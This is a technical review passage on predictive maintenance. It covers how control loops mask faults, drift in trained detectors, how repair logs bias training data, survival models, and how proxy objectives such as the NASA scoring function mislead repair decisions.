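In *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks*, Sun, Paiva and colleagues (2019) sorted the plant's 21 built-in faults by how well the controllers cope with them. Fault 5, a sudden change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water, is the clearest example of a fault that ends up visible only in the controllers' adjustments. About 32 variables start to oscillate, but ten hours later all 41 measurements are back to normal and only the flow of cooling water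 to the condenser remains abnormal. The controllers would compensate for a fouled condenser in much the same way.

Three of the five detectors that Sun and colleagues compared flagged every sample during fault 5, which lasted 40 hours in the simulation. The other two, which first compressed the 52 variables into a smaller number of combinations, flagged about a third of the samples. These two probably reacted to the first ten hours and then mostly stopped. Their inputs included the cooling-water flow, but compression had removed its deviation, which was the only one that lasted.

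Faults 3, 9 and 15 are harder to detect. Fault 3 is a step change in the temperature of feed D, and fault 9 is random variation in the same temperature. Fault 15 is a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, write that detectors miss these faults because their effects are small compared with the measurement noise and because the controllers keep many of the variables close to their setpoints. The three faults also produce similar readings, so the cause is hard to identify even when a change is detected.

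Many studies leave out these three faults. Li and Shao (2021), in *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection*, call this "the common rule" because the data show no observable change in mean or variance. Their compressed networks reach an average accuracy above 94%, but that figure excludes the faults that control hides best. Leaving them out can change a score considerably. Agarwal and colleagues list another group's results for a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell normal data from artificial imitations. It flagged an average of 75% of samples across the other 17 faults but between 8% and 13% for each of these three, so its average over all 20 was 65%.

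Sun and colleagues, by contrast, count it as a success that their neural network barely reacted to the same faults. The network predicts a range for each new reading and raises an alarm when the reading falls outside it. It flagged 5% of samples during faults 3 and 9 and 7% during fault 15, compared with 4.75% in normal operation. Sun and colleagues argue that the controllers are handling the faults, so an alarm would only distract operators and reduce their trust in the system.

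That argument is convincing for a change in feed temperature, which requires no repair, but much weaker for the sticking valve, which someone will eventually have to fix. A planner choosing next month's repairs may need an alarm that an operator can reasonably ignore tonight. The data may also contain more evidence of the sticking valve than the exclusion rule implies, since two simpler statistical models that kept all the variables flagged 27% and 37% of samples during fault 15. This is only a hint, because in the run for fault 3 the same two models pointed to several variables before the fault had started.

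### A feed loss that single-variable checks missed

Faults 3, 9 and 15 are mild, but feedback can also hide a severe fault from someone who looks at one variable at a time. In *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) simulated the same plant and added a small test signal to its purge-gas setpoint. They recorded the reactor pressure, the position of the reactor's cooling-water valve and component G's share of the product. They ran ten simulations of normal operation, ten with the loss of feed A, and ten with a step change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature.

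The researchers calculated frequency responses from each ten-hour run. These describe how strongly each output follows the test signal at different frequencies, and with what delay. They converted the responses into curves over time and used the normal runs to draw a band that should contain 95% of normal curves. During the feed loss, the curves for both the reactor pressure and the cooling-water valve stayed inside their bands, so checking the control effort (the valve) on its own was no better than checking the pressure.

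Lippi and colleagues then joined the three curves from each run and tested whether the groups of runs differed by more than chance. The feed-loss runs differed from the normal ones, but the runs with the changed cooling water did not. The Q-statistic, a standard multivariate measure that rises when variables stop moving together in the usual way, also went up during the feed loss. Values of T², another standard measure, overlapped across all three conditions.

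This is a small demonstration, with ten runs per condition and two disturbances, and the method approximates a nonlinear plant by a linear one. Calejo, the company that funded the work, employs two of the three authors. A bigger limitation is that the three outputs did not include the plant's flow meter on the A feed itself. Every method that Sun and colleagues tested on all 52 variables flagged 100% of samples during the same fault. The study therefore shows that separate checks on a few outputs can miss a severe fault, but not that feedback hides this fault when all the plant's instruments are used.

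The method also discards constant offsets. It therefore raised no false alarm when the cooling-water temperature changed, because the valve moved to a new position but the plant otherwise responded as before. However, the exchanger's slowly rising valve position is also an offset. The method might still detect fouling because fouling would weaken the response to a test signal, but Lippi and colleagues did not try this.

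### Adding control effort to the inputs

The easiest remedy is to give the maintenance model the control input along with the measurements. Alamir and Dion (2024) tested this in *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems*, using a simulated car throttle in which a controller holds the angle of a plate that regulates airflow. In three of six one-hour simulations, they changed one property of the throttle's motor by 30%. Checking whether the angle left its normal range was "barely useful", because the controller kept the angle where it should be. Checking the control input revealed much more, but one of the three changes did not push the input outside its normal range either, and became clear only when the detector compared the input with the other readings.

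In the same simulations, adding the control input was not always enough to detect the fault. Alamir and Dion gave both the angle and the control input to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it. It averaged 0.50 on a scale where 0.5 means ranking faulty periods above healthy ones no better than chance. A method that looks for points with few close neighbours averaged 0.83 on the same two signals.

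Esna Ashari and Feron tested fault detection on a laboratory helicopter under feedback control by comparing its movements with those a model predicted from the controller's commands. All three of their detection methods found the faults the researchers introduced, including a small mass on one propeller and a heavier one on the main arm. These were abrupt changes, so the experiment provides little evidence about wear that develops over months.

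Plants usually record valve positions already, so collecting the data takes little extra work. Explaining the alarms takes more, because a model that receives the valve position without the cooling water's temperature will report fouling every summer. If the historian stores the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's measured position, a worn linkage looks the same as a fouled exchanger.

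### Injecting test signals

Engineers can also deliberately move the process slightly and measure the response. On the exchanger, they might lower the setpoint by 1 °C for an hour. The valve of a clean exchanger would open by 3 points, but in week 40, with k at 0.60, it would have to open by 5. A constant thermometer bias would not change the response, so engineers can distinguish fouling from drift without a second thermometer. The test cannot separate fouling from a worn linkage, because both require a larger command. Early fouling is also hard to detect, because in week 11 the valve would move 3.4 points instead of 3, and noise could easily hide the difference.

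Agarwal and colleagues used test signals to expose the three hard-to-detect Tennessee Eastman faults, 3, 9 and 15. They varied the separator temperature setpoint to force the condenser valve to move, which exposes its sticking (fault 15). They varied the D feed ratio to expose random variation in that feed's temperature (fault 9). A neural network trained on examples of each fault then detected faults 3, 9 and 15 in 82%, 99% and 100% of samples, respectively, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%.

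These results probably overstate what the signals alone achieve. The competing figures come from earlier studies that apparently used no test signals, but the new system also uses a different network, which may account for some of the improvement. One of the earlier networks had already reached 79% on fault 3. The new system also did poorly on two faults outside the hard group, detecting about 43% of samples for fault 10 and 40% for fault 19. It was also trained on labelled examples of every fault, which few plants have. Agarwal and colleagues mention an alternative, adding up small deviations over time, which doesn't disturb the process but detects these faults only after a long delay.

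Every test signal wears the valves it moves and pushes the product away from its target. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise keeping the movements small and the tests short, but their own signal lasted 40 time steps and recurred every four hours. If a time step is the plant's three-minute sampling interval, each test took two hours. They assumed that the tests would have little effect on profit and did not measure the effect. Safety also limits where a plant can inject a signal. Lippi and colleagues chose the purge gas because a signal in the reactor's temperature could have started a runaway reaction.

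A plant could reduce these drawbacks by testing only when the valve position looks abnormal, or by treating the setpoint changes that operators make anyway as tests. For fouling that takes a year to develop, a test every few weeks would be enough.

### Watching for lost control authority

Control authority is the controller's remaining ability to correct a disturbance. When it runs out, a system that seemed healthy can fail quickly. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from aviation, the crash of Sriwijaya Air flight SJ-182 in January 2021. Investigators attributed the loss of control to accumulated faults and to control systems that overcompensated and reacted late.

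Van Beers and colleagues looked for early signs of such failures in drones. A system near instability tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, so the correlation between successive readings, called lag-1 autocorrelation, should rise. They tested this in 247 flights of a four-rotor drone with 0%, 10% or 15% damage to a propeller blade. The drone consistently lost control at around 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions.

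At 10% damage the drone still followed almost the same path as an undamaged one, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds was higher. Rotor speed is close to the control effort, where the feedback formula predicts the symptom will appear. The signal was faint, though. A randomly chosen flight with 10% damage had a higher autocorrelation than an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, this rose to 76%. An alarm based on a single flight would often be wrong, so a monitor would need to combine data from many flights.

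The method needs frequent, accurate readings and a record of healthy operation to compare them with, but no model of the machine. A historian that keeps only hourly averages would remove the fast variation the method depends on. A rise in autocorrelation doesn't show what caused it or how close the failure is. The drones failed through growing oscillations, whereas the exchanger fails because its valve reaches the end of its travel, so the result may not apply to the exchanger.

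A simpler warning for the exchanger is an alarm on the valve position. Set at 80% open, it would go off in week 38, about 12 weeks before the valve is fully open and 27 weeks before the stream reaches the safe limit. It costs almost nothing, though an unusually hot stream could set it off on a clean exchanger. The alarm also depends on an accurate outlet thermometer. If the thermometer drifted low by 0.1 °C a week while the exchanger fouled, the valve would not reach 80% until week 60. The stream would then be at 66 °C, but the operators' screen would show 60 °C.

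## How plant changes and repairs distort the training data

The valve alarm at 80% open suits a particular exchanger and valve. If engineers replace the valve with one that passes twice as much coolant, a clean exchanger needs it only 25% open, so the alarm goes off in week 69 instead of week 38. The alarm then comes about 6 weeks before the valve is fully open instead of about 12, even though every sensor is accurate and nobody has changed the alarm. A trained model depends on many more details of the plant than this alarm does, and most of them are undocumented.

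Repairs cause a different problem because engineers need records of failures to train a model, and good repairs prevent those failures.

### Changed inputs and changed relations

The data a model learns from can be written as a joint probability of inputs x and outcomes y, which splits into two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each combination of readings occurs. P(y | x) is the chance of an outcome, such as failure within 30 days, given those readings. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) calls a change in P(x) data drift. Most authors call a change in P(y | x) concept drift, which means that the same readings imply a different risk. Ordinary events in a plant can cause either form of distribution shift.

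| Change in the plant | What shifts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal load | Inputs | A compressor runs at summer loads that never occurred in its winter training data |
| New feedstock | Inputs | A thicker oil raises a pump's motor current above anything in the training data |
| Replaced bearing | Relation to failure | A new make of bearing vibrates more when healthy, so the old warning level no longer indicates wear |
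| Altered control logic | Relation to failure | Two pumps now share the flow, so a current that was normal for one pump now indicates a fault |

The categories can overlap. If the thicker oil is also more corrosive, the pump will fail sooner at the same readings, and both parts of the formula change.

Control logic can make a healthy wind turbine look faulty. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) describes turbines that turn their blades out of strong wind to limit the load on them. If an operator introduced this mode after engineers had trained a model to predict power from wind speed, the turbine would produce less power than predicted even though nothing was broken.

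More varied training data can solve many problems with shifted inputs. In *CARE to Compare* (2024), Gück, Roelofs and Faulstich required at least a full year of data for each turbine so that models could learn the effects of the seasons. If the relation between the inputs and failure, P(y | x), has changed, more data from before the change does not help. This kind of change is also harder to detect than a shift in the inputs, because measuring P(y | x) requires outcomes, which for a pump means waiting for failures. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that engineers therefore often have to look for indirect signs, such as a change in the residuals.

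A maintenance model exists to detect ageing, but *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) counts the ageing of industrial equipment as drift, to which a model should adapt. Martinez, Viles and Cabrejas point out in *Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) that engineers should not update a model of normal behaviour because a component has worn, but may need to update it after recalibrating a sensor or replacing a component. Wear, recalibration and replacement can all produce a lasting change in the residuals.

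### A cooling change on a fleet of ships

The clearest field case is *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (Tveten and Stakkeland, 2024), which used 162 motor-years of data from 45 motors on 15 ships. Its model predicts a motor's winding temperature from the motor's power, speed, torque and cooling temperatures. An alarm goes off when the measured temperature stays well above the prediction.

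While turning an earlier version of this detector into a product, its developers found that motor temperatures had dropped suddenly on several ships. In their example, the residuals (measured minus predicted temperature) shifted from around zero to around −7 degrees and stayed there. The cause was maintenance work that had changed how the motors were cooled. The change was good for the motors but made the detector less able to catch overheating, because a motor that was 7 degrees too hot would now match the prediction.

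Real overheating is rare in these motors, so Tveten and Stakkeland added simulated faults, modelled on one actual incident, to the real data. They tested the data with the real cooling change, with the change removed, and with the change reversed, as if the cooling had become worse. One version of the detector kept its original baseline. Another subtracted a slowly updated average of past residuals, leaving out the most recent ones so that a fault in progress would not shift the average.

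| Cooling | Baseline | False alarms | Faults missed | Median warning before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (real change) | Original | 4 | 6.9% | 48 min |
| Better (real change) | Updated | 4 | 3.0% | 56 min |
| Unchanged | Original | 13 | 6.7% | 49 min |
| Unchanged | Updated | 4 | 5.8% | 49 min |
| Worse (simulated) | Original | 189 | 6.4% | 49 min |
| Worse (simulated) | Updated | 4 | 10.5% | 42 min |

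After the real change, the detector with the original baseline missed more than twice as many faults as the one with an updated baseline and gave eight minutes less warning. With worse cooling, it raised 189 false alarms instead of 4. It also caught more faults in that case, because its residuals were permanently high and even a small fault could set off the alarm.

A fixed limit of 130 °C caught every simulated fault under all three conditions, with at most one false alarm. It does not depend on a prediction, so it cannot become outdated in the same way. However, it typically gave only 15 minutes' warning. Tveten and Stakkeland also note that setting the limit that low required detailed knowledge of how the motors had run.

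Updating the baseline works here because the faults develop within hours, while the changes in cooling last more than a day. This method would miss fouling that builds up over a year, because the fouling would gradually become part of the baseline.

### How quickly a model goes out of date

A detector can also become unreliable without a single identifiable change. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, used data from SWaT, a small but fully working water-treatment plant for security research. Their detector looks for cyberattacks rather than wear, but it learns normal operation from sensor data much as a maintenance model does.

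The researchers trained the detector on data from 2015 and set the threshold to allow about one false alarm every three hours. On data from 2017, which contained no attacks, it raised three or four false alarms an hour. The same few sensors repeatedly triggered it, which suggests that their readings had shifted, although the researchers did not examine the signals in detail.

Koistinen and colleagues then tried resetting the 2015 model's threshold using the 2017 data and, separately, training a new model on the 2017 data. Both remedies brought false alarms on the 2019 data back to the intended rate, but neither detected the 2019 attacks well. The researchers take the failure of the new threshold as indirect evidence that the plant's configuration had changed as well as its readings. The 2019 attacks may also have been harder to detect. The plant data included only 11 of them, and the detector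 had caught only 20 of 41 attacks in 2015 at this kind of threshold. An operator who judged the updated detector by its false alarms would have concluded that it was working again.

Not every model loses accuracy steadily. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) followed forecasts for 16 series of processor and memory use on computer servers and found no gradual loss of accuracy across them, mostly just small fluctuations. Servers do not foul or corrode, so this is weak evidence about pumps, but it is a reason to measure a model's decline before retraining it every month.

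A simulation gives a rough idea of how much equipment wear a model can tolerate. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps changing network addresses to confuse attackers. Its digital twin, a learned model that forecasts the state of the SWaT plant as it runs, blocks any address change that it predicts would disturb the process. The researchers then made the twin's description of the equipment progressively less accurate.

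| Error in the twin | Tracking error | Departures from the safe range in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0 |
| Pump efficiency 5% lower | 0.062 | 0 |
| Pump efficiency 10% lower | 0.089 | 1 |
| Valve friction 15% higher | 0.134 | 3 |
| Combined degradation | 0.178 | 5 |

When the pump's efficiency was 10% lower, the tracking error (how far the process strays from its setpoint) rose by 85%, and the process left its safe range once. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the twin needs retraining when drift exceeds about 15%.

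That figure deserves caution because the tests covered losses in pump efficiency only up to 10%, and a 15% increase in valve friction had already caused three departures. The tests also changed the equipment only in the twin and left the simulated plant as new. They therefore measure the effect of an inaccurate model but not of a worn pump, which would also have less capacity to correct a disturbance. A separate check that compares water levels with flows was not tested on real wear either, and none of the tests used physical hardware.

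### Few failures and uncertain labels

A model may have very few failures to learn from, as in the well-studied case of the metro in Porto, Portugal. Its trains carry a compressor unit, with no backup, that supplies air for the doors and other equipment. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance using Data Streams* (2025) lists three failures in the data from January to June 2022: two air leaks and an oil leak. A second dataset, from late April to late July, contains one air leak and one oil leak.

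Jakobs, Veloso and Gama (2025), in *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction*, trained a neural network on the second dataset. It detected both failures more than two hours before the train's own low-pressure warning and raised no false alarms. They then found that a simpler rule was enough, which was to check whether the flow meter exceeds about 16 cubic metres an hour. Yet Veloso, Gama and colleagues (2022), in *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance*, had written that such failures typically escape fixed thresholds. Both can be true if nobody knew in advance which sensor to watch or where to set the limit.

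A perfect score on two failures is weak evidence, because a detector that catches only half of all failures would catch both one time in four. Jakobs and colleagues also report their alarm settings as the ones that led to the perfect score, so they may have chosen those settings after seeing the results.

The data used as examples of normal operation may also contain faults. Jakobs and colleagues treated everything before 1 June 2022 as free of failures, but the other Porto dataset records an oil leak from midday on 30 May to 2 June. If both datasets come from the same train, which is uncertain, those examples include 36 hours of a leaking compressor.

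Gück and colleagues had more failures to work with. Their dataset covers 89 years of operation across 36 wind turbines, with 44 labelled periods leading up to faults and 51 of normal operation. They could not always tell when a fault had begun. For one of the three wind farms, the log recorded only when each fault was reported, so they marked the preceding 14 days as faulty to keep them out of the training data. If a bearing had been wearing for three months before the report, about eleven weeks of its decline would still count as normal. For the other two farms, they say faults may have started earlier than labelled but are unlikely to have started later.

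The collection cannot be used to study how a model's performance changes over the years, because Gück and colleagues shifted the dates of each record by a random number of years to protect the owners' confidentiality. Moving a model between farms would also take extra work, since one farm's data has 86 features and another's has 957.

Some datasets avoid these judgements by using the machine's own alarms as labels. *Predicting Machine Failures from Multivariate Time Series* (Pinciroli Vago, Forbicini and Fraternali, 2024) does this for a wrapping machine, a blood refrigerator and a nitrogen generator. The labels are precise, but a model trained on them learns to predict alarms, and a fault that triggers no alarm counts as healthy operation in the training data.

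Work orders have the opposite weakness, because a person has looked at the machine but may have written little. "Replaced bearing" could mean that the bearing was damaged, or that the technician changed it because the pump was already open. "Checked, OK" could mean a false alarm or a fault that the technician did not find. The date may be when someone booked or closed the job, weeks away from when the damage began. An engineer has to guess when turning such entries into labels, and the model is then trained on those guesses.

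### Fifty repaired pumps

Even accurate records can distort a model's training if repairs prevented failures. Suppose a plant has 1,000 pumps and its model flags 50 of them, of which 40 would fail within three months without repair. The plant repairs all 50 before any fail. Of the other 950 pumps, 10 fail.

| Pumps | Number | Failures without repairs | Failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 40 | 0 |
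| Not flagged | 950 | 10 | 10 |

Precision is the share of flagged pumps that would have failed without repairs. The model flagged 50 pumps, and 40 of them would have failed, so its precision was 80%. Recall is the share of pumps that would have failed without repairs that the model flagged. There were 50 such pumps, and the model flagged 40 of them, so its recall was also 80%.

An engineer who calculates the same measures from the failure log gets zero for both, because none of the 50 flagged pumps failed and the model had not flagged any of the 10 that did.

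Retraining on this log builds the error into the next model. Suppose the first model flagged pumps with strong vibration and a hot bearing. In the log, pumps with those signs have a failure rate of 0%, compared with about 1% for the rest, so the new model learns that the signs are harmless or even indicate a slightly lower risk. If the pumps are similar over the next three months, the new model will not flag the 40 that need repair, and 50 pumps will fail instead of 10. The log will then record those failures along with their warning signs, so a third model can learn the link between them again.

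In real plants, planners skip some recommended repairs, and some repairs don't work. An engineer would probably question a precision of zero, but a milder version of the error is harder to notice. Suppose the plant repairs 45 of the 50 flagged pumps, chosen at random, and four of the remaining five fail. The log shows four failures among 50 flagged pumps, a rate of 8% instead of 80%. The new model still links the warning signs to failure but underestimates the risk by a factor of ten.

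### Censored records and survival models

Treating "repaired" as "did not fail" in the pump log is a mistake, because a repaired pump's record ends before anyone knows when the pump would have failed. Statisticians call such records censored and handle them with survival models, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (Cavus, 2025) applies to predictive maintenance.

Each machine's record has three parts: its readings x, the time t at which the record ends, and an indicator η, which is 1 if the machine failed at that time and 0 if the record is censored. The model estimates the survival function

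S(t | x) = Pr(T > t | x),

the probability that the failure time T is later than t. A machine that failed tells the model when failure occurred. A censored record tells it only that the machine lasted at least until t. In the usual method of fitting, each record therefore contributes

h(t | x)^η × S(t | x),

where h is the hazard, the failure rate at time t among machines that are still running. For a censored record η is 0, so the first factor is 1 and only the survival probability remains.

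For example, four pumps might fail after 400, 600, 700 and 900 hours, while technicians replace six others that still work at 1,000 hours. The average life of the four failed pumps is 650 hours. Counting the six replacements as failures raises the average to 860 hours. If the hazard is constant, the survival estimate of average life is the total running time divided by the number of failures, 8,600 / 4, or 2,150 hours. The other two figures are far too low because they don't account for how much longer the six replaced pumps could have run.

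This estimate assumes that, among pumps with the same recorded readings, those that leave the data at a given time are no more likely to fail soon than those that stay. Replacement at a fixed 1,000 hours satisfies this assumption because the schedule doesn't depend on a pump's condition. Predictive maintenance removes pumps because they seem about to fail, so a plant's records satisfy the assumption less the more thoroughly it follows its maintenance model. In the 1,000-pump example, a survival model without the vibration and temperature readings would treat the 50 repaired pumps as no more likely to fail than the other 950. It would predict about 0.5 failures among the 50, when 40 would have failed without repair. Adding the readings to the model does not solve this, because no pump with those warning signs stayed in service long enough to show whether it would fail.

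Survival models' predictions for individual machines are also quite uncertain. Cavus trained many of these models on a NASA dataset of simulated aircraft engines and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. For up to 40–45% of observations, at least one of the models kept gave a risk estimate that differed substantially from the best model's. Whether a planner repairs an engine or leaves it running could therefore depend on which of several similarly accurate models the plant installed.

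### Recovering what would have happened

The cheapest remedy is to record the condition of each part technicians remove. If they inspect the 50 flagged pumps and find serious damage in 40, the plant can calculate the true precision, 80%, without letting any pumps break. A photograph or a measured clearance is more useful than the word "worn", because almost every used pump has some wear.

This works only if the condition at repair reliably shows whether the pump would have failed. If technicians recognise the damage in only 30 of the 40 pumps, precision appears to be 60%. If they judge 48 of the 50 pumps to be damaged, it appears to be 96%. Knowing the model's prediction may also influence technicians, so it helps if the person who inspects the part hasn't seen it.

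Causal adjustment uses the flagged pumps that the plant did not repair to estimate what would have happened to the others without repairs. Each unrepaired pump counts as 1/q pumps, where q is the probability that a pump with the same records goes unrepaired. If the plant repairs 40 of the 50 flagged pumps, q is 0.2 and each of the 10 unrepaired pumps counts as five. If eight of them fail, the estimate is 8 × 5 = 40 failures, which is correct.

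The calculation assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to repair and the risk of failure. But a technician may have listened to the pumps and repaired all but the 10 that sounded healthiest, without writing anything down. If only three of those 10 fail, the estimate drops to 15. The method also needs some pumps of every kind to go unrepaired. In the original example the plant repaired all 50, so q is zero and there are no outcomes from unrepaired pumps to multiply. No statistical method can recover those outcomes from that log alone.

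The plant can get the missing cases by deliberately delaying some repairs. It could choose 10 of the 50 flagged pumps at random and keep them running under closer watch. Because the choice is random, unrecorded judgement doesn't affect which pumps stay in service, and the plant knows that q is exactly 0.2. About eight of the 10 would fail, but chance alone could easily make it six or ten, so the estimate for all 50 pumps could range from 30 to 50 failures.

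The plant has to accept those eight breakdowns to get the information, so the method makes sense only where a failure is cheap and harmless, such as on a pump with a working spare. It also works only if pumps the plant can safely leave alone fail in the same way as those it can't. A small pump in a warm storeroom may fail differently from a large one that handles hot solvent. Stopping the delayed pumps when they reach a damage limit, just before they break, reduces the risk but again works only if the damage predicts failure well.

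### Retraining or keeping the old model

Engineers who suspect a model is out of date must decide when to retrain it and on which data. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes periodic retraining, at fixed intervals, from informed retraining, which begins when a drift detector finds a change in the data. Tveten and Stakkeland believe periodic retraining is the most common in practice. It is easy to organise, but the model can go uncorrected for weeks after a plant change, and each scheduled update adds data from the latest repairs whether or not anyone has checked the labels.

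Drift detectors make many mistakes on real machines. Martinez and colleagues had four experts mark the periods in which the behaviour of 98 wind turbines changed over three years, then compared ten standard detectors with these labels. Depending on the detector, between 43% and 74% of alerts did not match a change the experts had marked (a precision of 0.57 to 0.26). The experts judged by eye and could also be wrong, but retraining automatically on every alert would still often be unnecessary. Checking by hand is impractical for a large operator, since a company with 1,000 turbines and ten models for each would have 10,000 models to supervise.

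Some systems avoid the decision by updating continuously. Martinez and colleagues reject this for fault detection because the model would gradually learn faults as normal. But Tveten and Stakkeland's continuously updated baseline did at least as well as their version that waited for a detected change. How quickly faults develop explains most of the disagreement. An overheating motor can fail within hours, before a delayed baseline can absorb the fault, but turbine gears wear over months, which gives the baseline time to learn the wear as normal.

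Training on a sliding window, which keeps only recent data, helps a model adapt quickly to a changed plant but discards old failures. On the Porto metro, a two-month window might contain two failures or none. Training on the full history keeps every failure but mixes data from before and after each change. Tveten and Stakkeland warn that a model's accuracy becomes unpredictable when its training data span such a change.

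For the plant with 1,000 pumps, keeping the old model may well be better than retraining it. If changes in the plant have reduced the model's recall from 80% to 60%, it still flags 30 of the 50 pumps that are going to fail. A model retrained on the uncorrected log could miss 40 of the 50, because earlier repairs made their warning signs look harmless. Retraining is better once the plant has corrected its labels, or if the old model is so inaccurate that technicians ignore it.

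After a documented change, such as new cooling fans, engineers can often inspect the machine, confirm that it is healthy, and reset only the model's baseline for normal operation. This requires no data from new failures, and the model keeps what it learned from old ones. If the residuals shift and nobody can find a reason, it is safer to inspect the machine before updating the model, because the shift may come from a fault that the model is supposed to detect.

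Resetting the baseline is not enough when the change affects how the machine fails. If a plant switches to a new type of bearing, data from old failures may no longer help predict new ones, and collecting new failure data may take years. Until then, the plant has to rely more on fixed limits and scheduled inspections, which depend less on assumptions about how the new bearing wears.

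## How maintenance decisions come to serve the wrong goal

Even with accurate sensors, recent data and correct labels, a model produces only an estimate. To decide on repairs using that estimate, engineers choose a measurable quantity to minimise or maximise, such as prediction error, false alarms or hours of uptime. These quantities are proxy objectives, which stand in for what the owners want, roughly the lowest total cost of repairs, failures and lost production at an acceptable level of safety. The best decision according to the proxy can still be expensive for the plant.

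### Early and late predictions

Engineers often train models of remaining useful life to minimise squared error, the square of the difference between predicted and true life. This penalises a prediction that is 20 days too long as much as one that is 20 days too short. But *Predictive Maintenance* (2026) points out that overestimating a combat aircraft engine's remaining life can lead to a failure in flight, while underestimating it wastes some of a component's useful life.

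Predicting the average of the possible remaining lifetimes minimizes expected squared error. Suppose machines with a certain set of readings are equally likely to have 20 or 80 days left. A model trained well to minimize this error predicts 50 days, the planner books the repair for day 50, and by then half the machines have failed. More data would not help, because 50 is the correct average.

The best-known alternative is NASA's asymmetric scoring function. It became widely known through a competition, PHM Challenge (2008), in which teams predicted how many more operating cycles simulated jet engines could run. With d as predicted life minus actual life, each prediction scores

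s = exp(−d/13) − 1 if d < 0 (early),

s = exp(d/10) − 1 if d ≥ 0 (late).

The scores for all engines are added up, and a lower total is better.

| Size of error | Squared error | Score if early | Score if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 cycles | 400 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| 50 cycles | 2,500 | 46 | 147 |
| 100 cycles | 10,000 | 2,190 | 22,025 |

A single prediction that is 100 cycles late adds as much to the NASA score as about 3,400 predictions that are 20 cycles late. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) therefore recommends also tracking ordinary error measures, which are less sensitive to outliers. In *Auditing Operating-Condition Normalization in C-MAPSS Remaining Useful Life Evaluation*, Gupta found that rescaling the sensor readings separately for each operating condition improved the score on two sets of simulated engines, but the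 largest 5% of engine comparisons accounted for 89.5% of the gains on one set and 73.5% on the other.

The score penalises late predictions more than early ones, but it doesn't measure a plant's costs either. For the machines with 20 or 80 days left, a prediction of about 45 days has the best expected score, but it is still too late for half of them. A prediction of 20 days scores four times worse. Suppose a repair costs 5,000 and a failure 100,000. Booking repairs for day 45 gives an average of 32.5 more days of service at an average cost of 52,500, or about 1,600 a day. Booking them just before day 20 gives 20 days for 5,000, or 250 a day. The score's exponential penalty also doesn't fit this plant's costs, because a repair booked one day after the failure costs as much as one booked 100 days after it.

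*A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (2023) proposes comparing algorithms by the long-run maintenance cost per unit of time that results from their predictions. The same algorithm can then rate well under one repair policy and badly under another, so engineers have to choose the policy before they can rank the algorithms.

### Tuning a model to its score

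In the 2008 competition, the winning team adjusted its predictions to suit the score. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, report that the team capped its life estimates to reduce the risk of penalties for late predictions. The organisers had added a final test set after many people pointed out that entrants could tune their algorithms against the public leaderboard. They deliberately changed the distribution of lifetimes in that set, partly to check for capped estimates.

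The best leaderboard score was 512 for 218 engines, or 2.3 per engine. On the final set, the best score was 5,636 for 435 engines, or 13 per engine. The limit on life estimates may explain only part of this rise, since the final set could also have been harder in other ways. Such a limit is also fairly harmless in practice, because a planner would leave an engine alone whether it had 130 or 200 cycles left.

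Rankings also depended on which measure was used. In the final set, the second-placed entry had a smaller average error than the winner, 15.4 cycles versus 16.2. Ramasso and Saxena conclude that there may be no universal measure and that engineers should choose one to suit the application.

Papers can also misstate which errors get the larger penalty. *Explicit Context Integrated Recurrent Neural Network for Sensor Data Applications* (2023) prints the formula with the two constants swapped, though its text correctly states that late predictions are penalized more. *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) prints the constants correctly but wrongly describes underestimates as late. These mistakes may be only in the write-ups. But if an engineer copied the swapped constants into a training program, a prediction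 20 cycles late would get a penalty of 3.7 and one 20 cycles early would get 6.4, so the model would learn to favor late predictions, the more dangerous error.

### When a repair pays

A planner who has a probability of failure instead of a predicted lifetime can compare costs directly. If a repair costs c, a failure costs C, and the repair always prevents the failure, repair is cheaper on average when

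p × C > c, or p > c / C.

With c at 5,000 and C at 100,000, repair pays when the probability of failure is above 5%.

Maximizing accuracy, the share of machines classified correctly, leads to a different threshold. Accuracy is highest at a threshold of 50%, where the model predicts failure only for machines that are more likely to fail than not. Suppose the exact probability of failure in the next three months is known for each of 1,000 machines: 900 have a 1% chance, 80 have a 20% chance and 20 have a 70% chance.

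| Rule | Repairs | Expected failures | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair none | 0 | 39 | 96.1% | 3.9 million |
| Repair above 50% | 20 | 25 | 96.9% | 2.6 million |
| Repair above 5% | 100 | 9 | 92.1% | 1.4 million |
| Repair all | 1,000 | 0 | 3.9% | 5.0 million |

The most accurate rule skips 80 of the 100 machines that are worth repairing, and costs 1.2 million more than the 5% rule. Repairing those 80 would prevent 16 failures, but the other 64 repairs would count as errors because those machines would not have failed.

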